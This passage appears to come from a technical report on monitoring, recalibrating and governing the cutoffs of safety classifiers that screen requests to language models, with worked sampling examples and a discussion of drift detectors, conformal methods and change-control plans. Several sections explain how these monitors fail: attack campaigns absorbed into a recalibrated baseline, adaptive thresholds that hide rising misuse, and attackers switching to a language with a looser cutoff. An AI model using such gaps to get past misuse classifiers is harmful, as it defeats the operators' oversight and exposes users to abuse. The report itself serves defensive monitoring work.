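Sampling near the cutoff helps when harmful requests that go unflagged tend to score just below it. Suppose 10 million unflagged requests include 1,000 harmful ones, 900 of them among the 100,000 requests closest to the cutoff. A random sample of 30,000 from all the unflagged requests would contain about three harmful ones. If the operator instead drew half of the sample from the 100,000 closest to the cutoff, that half would contain about 135. If the number of harmful requests near the cutoff then doubled, the count in that half would rise to about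 270, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The fully random sample would show a rise from about three to about six, which could easily happen by chance.

To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to correct for the oversampling. Each miss in the sample from near the cutoff stands for about 7 requests, and each miss in the other half stands for 660. The estimate then has a standard error of about 27%, compared with 58% for the random sample.

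*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses similar weights to count rare false positives, because a small random sample may contain none and give an estimate of zero. How much labelling this saves depends on how the operator divides the scores into groups. In simulations on online comments, the best scheme in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) saved up to half the labelling, but the worst did no better than random sampling. The paper recommends groups with equal numbers of cases and a small pilot sample to decide how many to label in each. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples likely errors more often within each group, and its grouping protects the estimate when scores are poorly calibrated.

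Sampling near the cutoff does little to guarantee that few harmful requests are missed, though. In the example, even if reviewers found nothing harmful in the 15,000 requests from the other 99% of traffic, they could conclude only that at most about 1 in 5,000 requests in that traffic is harmful. Some misses also score far from the cutoff. Sandoval and Topcu found that their classifiers often gave confident "safe" verdicts to the unsafe content they missed. A probe that used only the score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less of this content than one that used the classifier's internal activations.

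A second person should check every apparent miss, because reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a random sample of 30,000 requests will produce about 30 false misses alongside the three real ones.

### Adding model-made labels

Another way to reduce human labeling is to have a second model label many more cases and use the human labels to correct its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one human label and 15 model-made labels at each step.

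Suppose the error rate is 20% according to the model-made labels. On the cases that people also labelled, it is 18% according to the model-made labels and 25% according to the human labels. The corrected estimate is 20% + (25% − 18%) = 27%. A poor labelling model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method can also give the model-made labels less weight if they have been unreliable.

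At each step, the method averages the estimated error rate since monitoring began and computes a lower confidence limit that holds at all times. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance the operator has chosen.

In the main test on language models, a small model answered benchmark questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 using human labels alone, so the extra labels shortened the delay from 250 steps to 220. The alarm came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest model tested and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In an image test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using human labels alone. A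 method that used no human labels during monitoring never raised an alarm.

In runs with no harmful drift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is lenient for a system that might trigger retraining. A stricter limit would make detection slower.

Averaging since the start also makes the method slower to detect deterioration the longer the system has worked well. If the same deterioration had begun abruptly at step 2,000 instead of 200, the average would have passed the limit at about step 2,800. The operator could restart the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. The method also works better for common errors than for rare misuse. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and people label one randomly chosen request per step, they will almost never label a harmful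 one, so their labels will do little to correct the labelling model's mistakes on the cases that matter most.

### The drift detector's own threshold

These detectors' alarm levels can be wrong for the same reasons as the cutoffs they monitor. Leong set each KS threshold from 50 unchanged streams, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The measured rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Sampling error could explain much of this spread, though Leong didn't test that. If an operator sets a threshold at the second-highest of 50 independent values, the true false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of being between 0.7% and 9.1%.

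A change in harmless traffic can also make the threshold too strict. Leong's KS test had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on harmless prompts from a single dataset. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mix of five harmless sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, which Leong assembled to resemble production traffic. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample of this mix lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on practically every stream in one run, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another.

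A threshold can also be too lenient. In a second experiment, Xin and colleagues applied a toxicity classifier to DynaHate, which includes hate speech written to fool classifiers. The toxic comments it missed rose by 13 percentage points as a share of all comments. The test that compared overall wording reached 0.28, just below its alarm threshold of 0.30. Several other monitors raised alarms, including one based on the classifier's average uncertainty, which needs no labels. Xin and colleagues say operators should choose these thresholds according to how much risk they will tolerate.

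Recalibrating a drift detector on recent traffic can make it miss new attacks. Sandoval and Topcu simulated five series of attack campaigns. After updating the probes to handle each campaign, they added it to the reference traffic. In two of the series, the last campaign raised no alarm because the reference contained so much attack material that the new campaign didn't stand out. An operator should therefore audit recent traffic before using it to reset a drift detector, or an attack already under way may become part of the baseline.

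## Adjusting a threshold after drift

An operator who finds that a threshold has drifted can reset it, retrain the classifier behind it, send more cases to reviewers, or set a separate cutoff for part of the traffic. Software can also adjust the cutoff continuously, but if it follows every change in the scores, it will adjust to a slow rise in misuse too.

### Choosing a repair

Resetting the cutoff takes the least work, because it needs only the existing classifier and a fresh sample of harmless cases. It suits a threshold failure, in which harmful cases still outscore harmless ones. A reset brings the FPR back to budget but can reduce detection, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' prompts. If only the scores of harmful requests have dropped, a reset to the same budget leaves the cutoff where it was.

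A cutoff set on a small fresh sample may be no better than the old one. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tests a detector of watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI output. It repeats the calibration on 20 random splits of the same data, each with 200 cases for setting the cutoff and 800 for testing it. With a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the FPR on the test cases averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. An operator whose FPR had risen from 5% to 7% could therefore reset the cutoff on 200 cases and end up with an even higher FPR.

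If the ranking has failed, the classifier needs retraining. Retraining takes longer than moving the cutoff and requires labelled examples of the new traffic. It also changes the scores, so the operator still has to set a new cutoff. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if the new model beats the current one on held-out questions from the new topic (p < 0.10 in a sign test) and loses at most five percentage points of accuracy on older topics. With Qwen3-0.6B, this procedure reached 70.5% accuracy, the highest of the training methods they compared. With Qwen3-4B, it finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the others because the test was too strict.

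While the operator prepares either repair, reviewers can take more of the uncertain cases, and their decisions supply labels for setting the new cutoff. But drift may already have filled the review queue. Suppose a service blocks requests that score above the cutoff for a 0.1% FPR and reviews those that score between that cutoff and the lower one for a 1% FPR. Reviewers then see 0.9% of harmless traffic. If harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation, as in the earlier example, reviewers see 2.9%, about three times as much, even before the operator widens the review band.

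Separate cutoffs suit drift that affects one identifiable part of the traffic, such as the drift caused by the software upgrade on the Scottish X-ray machines. Each part needs enough calibration data to set its cutoff. Separate cutoffs are also risky if users can choose which one applies to them. For example, if requests in one language face a looser cutoff, attackers can switch to that language.

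Saeed and colleagues used one cutoff for each familiar type of question, and a stricter one for unfamiliar questions and for everything that arrived after a drift alarm. This combination had little effect on their results. The quality of the confidence score and the choice of calibration data mattered more.

### Keeping a cutoff's meaning across model versions

A company that retrains its classifier every few weeks would have to ask customers to reset their cutoffs each time. It can avoid this by converting raw scores into false-positive rates before customers see them. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method for doing this that Cisco, a vendor of AI security products, uses and has released as open-source software.

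For each new version, the developer scores a large set of harmless cases and sorts the results. Setting the threshold at the kth highest of n scores gives a false positive rate (FPR) of about k/n, with a small correction. The software then converts each raw score to a fixed scale on which a threshold of 0.3 always gives an FPR of 1% and 0.5 gives 0.1%. Suppose 0.1% of harmless cases scored above 0.62 in the old version and above 0.83 in the new one. The old conversion turns 0.62 into 0.5 and the new one turns 0.83 into 0.5, so a customer who blocks at 0.5 doesn't have to change anything.

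Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit the conversion and 139,315 others to check it.

| Converted cutoff | Target FPR | Raw score | FPR on the other transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.05% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.10% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.009% |

Customers would struggle to choose raw-score cutoffs themselves, because the step from an FPR of 0.1% to 0.01% covers almost the entire score range. The last row is based on only 13 false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin's rule of thumb is that estimating an FPR of p to within half its value takes about 16/p harmless cases, or 16,000 for 0.1%.

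The test favoured the method because it used one detector and data from a single source, so it included neither a model update nor drift. Fraud scores may also behave differently from scores on language-model traffic. Even if a new version missed twice as many attacks, the method would still give it a scale on which 0.5 means 0.1%. Cisco says in its announcement of the software that the method doesn't replace fresh harmless data, drift monitoring or checks on detection.

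### Weighted conformal prediction

Sometimes the operator has old calibration data with reliable labels and new traffic without any. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, reuse the old data by giving more weight to cases that have become more common. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is how common an input like x is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. When a new case x arrives, calibration case i gets the share

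pᵢ(x) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case gets w(x) divided by the same total. To control false alarms, the operator adds up the shares of the harmless calibration cases that score at least as high as the new case, includes the new case's own share, and flags the case if the sum is at most α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 harmless requests in English and 100 in other languages, and the cutoff flags five from each group, for an FPR of 1%. If half of the new harmless traffic is in other languages, the FPR rises to 2.8%. To match the new traffic, each English request in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each request in another language gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Bringing the weighted FPR back to 1% requires a higher cutoff.

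The correction makes the calibration data less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which in this example is 360 instead of 1,000. Some guarantees weaken much more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one tiny group becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly changes. A bound based on the largest weight is then as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

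The guarantee holds if the operator knows the density ratios and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. In practice the operator has to estimate the ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability q of being new, that input's weight is q/(1 − q). They tested this on aircraft-wing noise data with only five input variables, aiming for 90% coverage. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

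The method can fail without warning on safety classifiers, which represent each prompt with hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that it failed on three of the four classifiers tested. With so many dimensions and only 300 calibration cases, the second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration case almost no chance of being new, and all the weights fell to the minimum the software allowed. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, but they also put the effective sample size close to its maximum of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

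Leong then reduced the prompts' representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs, which violates the method's main assumption. The classifiers didn't change, so coverage could rise only because the prediction sets included more labels. Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both "safe" and "unsafe", and a person would have to decide those cases.

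Before trusting the weights, an operator can test the second classifier on held-out prompts to see whether it has merely memorised its training prompts. This happened in another of Leong's tests, where the old and new prompts both came from the same harmless data. The classifier still told them apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, barely better than chance.

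### Giving old data less weight

An operator who can't estimate density ratios can still trust recent data more. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance according to its age. They then bound how much conformal coverage can fall below its target. If the cases are independent, the loss is at most

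2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distribution of case i and that of the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Suppose half of 1,000 calibration cases predate a software update and are at a distance of 0.10 from today's scores, while the other half are recent and at 0.005. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 10.5 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the old cases to 0.1 lowers it to 2.7 points, and discarding them lowers it to 1.0. Even that last bound only guarantees that an FPR with a 1% budget stays below 2%. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the operator doesn't know the distances, so can't compute the bound from data alone. Barber and colleagues say the result is meaningless if the bound is very large.

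Reducing the weight of old data quickly also rules out strict budgets. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, a case loses half its weight after 69 more arrive. The weights add up to no more than 99, so no budget below 1% has a finite cutoff. A 0.1% budget requires weights that fall ten times more slowly. Unlike the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, this method keeps its full guarantee if nothing has changed.

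### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to model how the data have changed. They adjust the budget after each case according to whether the system has just made an error:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the budget used to compute the cutoff at step t, errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The table applies the rule to harmless requests, where an error is a false alarm, with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05.

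| Step | Budget | False alarm? | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | no | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | yes | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | no | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | yes | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | yes | −2.5% |

Each false alarm lowers the budget by 4.5 points, which raises the cutoff, and each correct decision raises the budget by half a point. When the budget is negative, the system flags nothing, so it produces no false alarms and the budget recovers.

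This feedback keeps the long-run error rate on target however the data change. After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a 10% target and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. In their tests on predicting share price volatility, a fixed method failed badly for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near its target.

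A long-run average can hide bad periods, and this matters most for the small budgets that blocking classifiers need. With a 0.1% target and a step size of 0.005, one false alarm makes the budget negative, and the system then flags nothing, not even harmful requests, until about 800 more harmless requests have passed. A step size of 0.0001 avoids such gaps, but the formula then guarantees an average within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about ten million cases. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), notes that the best step size depends on how fast the data change, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

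The method also requires knowing whether each decision was an error. With share prices, this is known the next day. An operator whose reviewers check every flag could use the method to control false alarms, because nearly all unflagged requests are harmless and the operator can count them as correct. To control misses, the operator would need to know which unflagged requests were harmful.

### Learning from users' feedback

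A model that can decline to answer gets feedback only on the answers it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that adjusts the model's confidence cutoff using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible cutoffs and picks a cutoff at random for each question, favouring those with higher weights. It then lowers the weights of cutoffs that would have led to a wrong answer or an abstention, and lowers them much more for wrong answers.

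One user reaction provides information about many cutoffs. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8 and the user gives a thumbs-down, every cutoff up to 0.8 would have led to the same wrong answer, so the method can lower all their weights at once. When the questions changed from TriviaQA to the harder Natural Questions, the error rate rose sharply without this step, but GPT-5.4's error rate stayed under control when the method included it.

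The formal guarantee is looser than these results. It limits how far wrong answers can exceed the target, and the limit shrinks as the number of questions grows. After 30,000 questions, the limit is still about 7 percentage points, averaged over all questions asked, at 95% confidence.

The guarantee also applies only to the stream as a whole. In further tests with a 10% target and 60,000 questions, Lee and colleagues mixed the two datasets in different proportions.

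| Share of Natural Questions | GPT-5.4's error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

In these tests, which also included a Llama model, the error rate was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA, whatever the mix of questions. People who ask harder questions would therefore see two to four times as many wrong answers, even when the overall error rate meets the target.

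The feedback in these experiments came from a smaller model that could see the correct answer. Real users often don't know the answer, and most never click either feedback button. User feedback would also mislead a blocking classifier, since attackers who get past it don't report the mistake.

### How an adaptive threshold absorbs harm

Adaptive thresholds are most tempting when there are no labels. Software can raise the cutoff after each alarm and lower it when there is none, which keeps the alarm rate constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, argues that this makes the alarm rate useless as evidence of safety, because the cutoff adapts to real harm in the same way as to harmless drift.

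Suppose a service resets its cutoff every night to flag 10,000 of its 10 million daily requests. Over several months, harmful requests rise from 100 to 20,000 a day. The service still flags 10,000 a day, so a chart of the flag rate doesn't show the increase. Even if the classifier ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, 10,000 harmful requests now get through each day.

Atarmla works out the effect exactly for a cutoff q that changes after every score:

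qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the score raised an alarm and η is the step size. The rule looks like that of Gibbs and Candès, but eₜ counts every alarm, correct or not. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, an alarm raises the cutoff by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005.

If a fault suddenly raises all scores by δ, it causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, or about 80 for a jump of four standard deviations. The alarm rate then returns to normal, even though the fault is still there.

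A slow fault is harder to notice. If scores rise by c per step, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, however far they have already risen. A rise of 0.001 standard deviations per step adds only two percentage points, so the rate is still 12% after 8,000 steps, when scores have risen by eight standard deviations. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26%, but a gradual rise of eight never took it above 14%.

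Changing the step size doesn't solve the problem. With a larger step, the threshold adapts to faults faster, and with a smaller one, the alarm rate stays wrong for longer after a harmless change.

The argument also applies to other monitors that use only the scores. Suppose an operator wants no alarm when harmless drift moves scores by up to 0.1 a week in either direction. If harmless drift lowers scores by 0.1 a week while a fault raises them by 0.2, the scores rise by 0.1 a week. Harmless drift alone could cause the same rise, so no test on the scores can distinguish the two cases. In general, a monitor that must not raise an alarm for harmless drift up to a given speed can't be relied on to detect faults that move scores at up to twice that speed.

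Atarmla's exact figures come from artificial scores and from faults that shift every score equally. Misuse usually affects a small share of requests, so the figures won't carry over to it directly. However, the example with 20,000 harmful requests doesn't assume an equal shift. It applies equally to nightly, monthly and continuous resets if the operator sets the cutoff on recent traffic without checking what is in it.

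### Limiting what a threshold can absorb

One option is to compare new scores with a frozen reference, as Leong's drift detector does, so that shifts in the scores don't become part of the baseline. Atarmla objects that this works only if the operator treats every shift as suspicious, which isn't possible when some drift is legitimate. Leong's detector, for example, raised many more false alarms on varied harmless traffic.

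Labels are a better answer, because the impossibility result applies to monitors that use only scores. If reviewers check a random sample of the traffic and confirm which cases are harmless, the operator can set the cutoff on those alone, and a rise in misuse no longer pushes it up. An independent benchmark can also help. The London researchers reset the threshold of Google's mammography AI by comparing its recall rate with that of human readers, which didn't depend on the AI. Labelled audits are expensive when harm is rare.

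The operator can also limit how far software may move the cutoff before a person has to approve the change. Once the cutoff reaches the limit, it stays fixed, so any further rise in scores produces visible extra alarms. The limit has to be tight, because even a small rise in the cutoff can let through most of the attacks that score just above it. A rule that lets software make the classifier stricter but requires a person to loosen it is safer still, though users then get more false alarms until someone has looked at the data.

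Finally, the operator can watch the cutoff as well as the alarm rate. In Atarmla's rule, the total number of extra alarms equals the distance the cutoff has moved divided by the step size. A slow fault that barely affects the alarm rate therefore causes a clear, steady climb in the cutoff. The climb doesn't prove harm, but the operator can use it to decide when to pay for an audit.

The alarm rate should also have narrower limits than usual, because the adjustments make it unusually steady. Over 800 steps its standard deviation was 0.40 percentage points, while the standard formula for independent alarms gives 1.06. When a drift added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, Atarmla detected it in all 40 runs with limits based on the 0.40 figure, but in none with limits based on the standard formula.

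### Change control

A shadow deployment can show what a new cutoff would change before it takes effect. If only the cutoff moves, the two versions disagree only on requests that score between the old and new cutoffs, so reviewers can concentrate on those. Suppose a higher cutoff would reduce flags from 10,000 to 8,000 a day. If reviewers check a random 299 of the 2,000 requests that would no longer be flagged and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the 2,000 are harmful. That still allows 20 harmful requests a day, a large share if the classifier was catching only 90. Checking all 2,000 would take about five reviewer-days and show how many were harmful that day.

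The operator also needs a record of each cutoff, because the same number can mean a different FPR after the next retraining. A useful record includes:

- the versions of the classifier and of everything that feeds it, such as the software that extracts text from files
- the calibration cases with their dates and scores, and how the operator decided they were harmless
- the budget, the method, and the FPR for each important group of users
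- the detection rate on a fixed set of attacks
- who approved the change, and which earlier cutoff to restore if it goes wrong.

Each new cutoff should be compared with the first approved version as well as the latest one. A reset that loses 3% of the remaining detections looks minor, but after ten such resets the classifier catches only 74% of what it originally caught. The update test by Saeed and colleagues has this weakness because it compares each new model only with the current one and allows a loss of up to five points on older topics each time.

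Medical regulation offers a working model for deciding such changes in advance. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI-enabled device. The manufacturer can then make the preapproved changes without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

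According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The table shows how a developer might fill in each part for a misuse classifier.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Reset the cutoff after each model update, within a stated range |
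| Method | Use 10,000 recent requests that reviewers have confirmed as harmless, a 0.1% budget with 95% confidence, and a week of shadow deployment |
| Impact assessment | Compare detection on a fixed set of attacks and false alarms by language and field of work, and restore the old cutoff if either gets worse by more than a stated amount |

Writing the limits down before any drift occurs makes it harder to loosen a cutoff under pressure from complaints or a long review queue. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes. A software upgrade like the one in Scotland would fit, but the arrival of COVID-19 would not have. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that the FDA's guidance also specifies when a modification still requires a new submission. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent would be a rule that any change outside the plan goes to a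 named person, with fresh labels from both sides of the cutoff.
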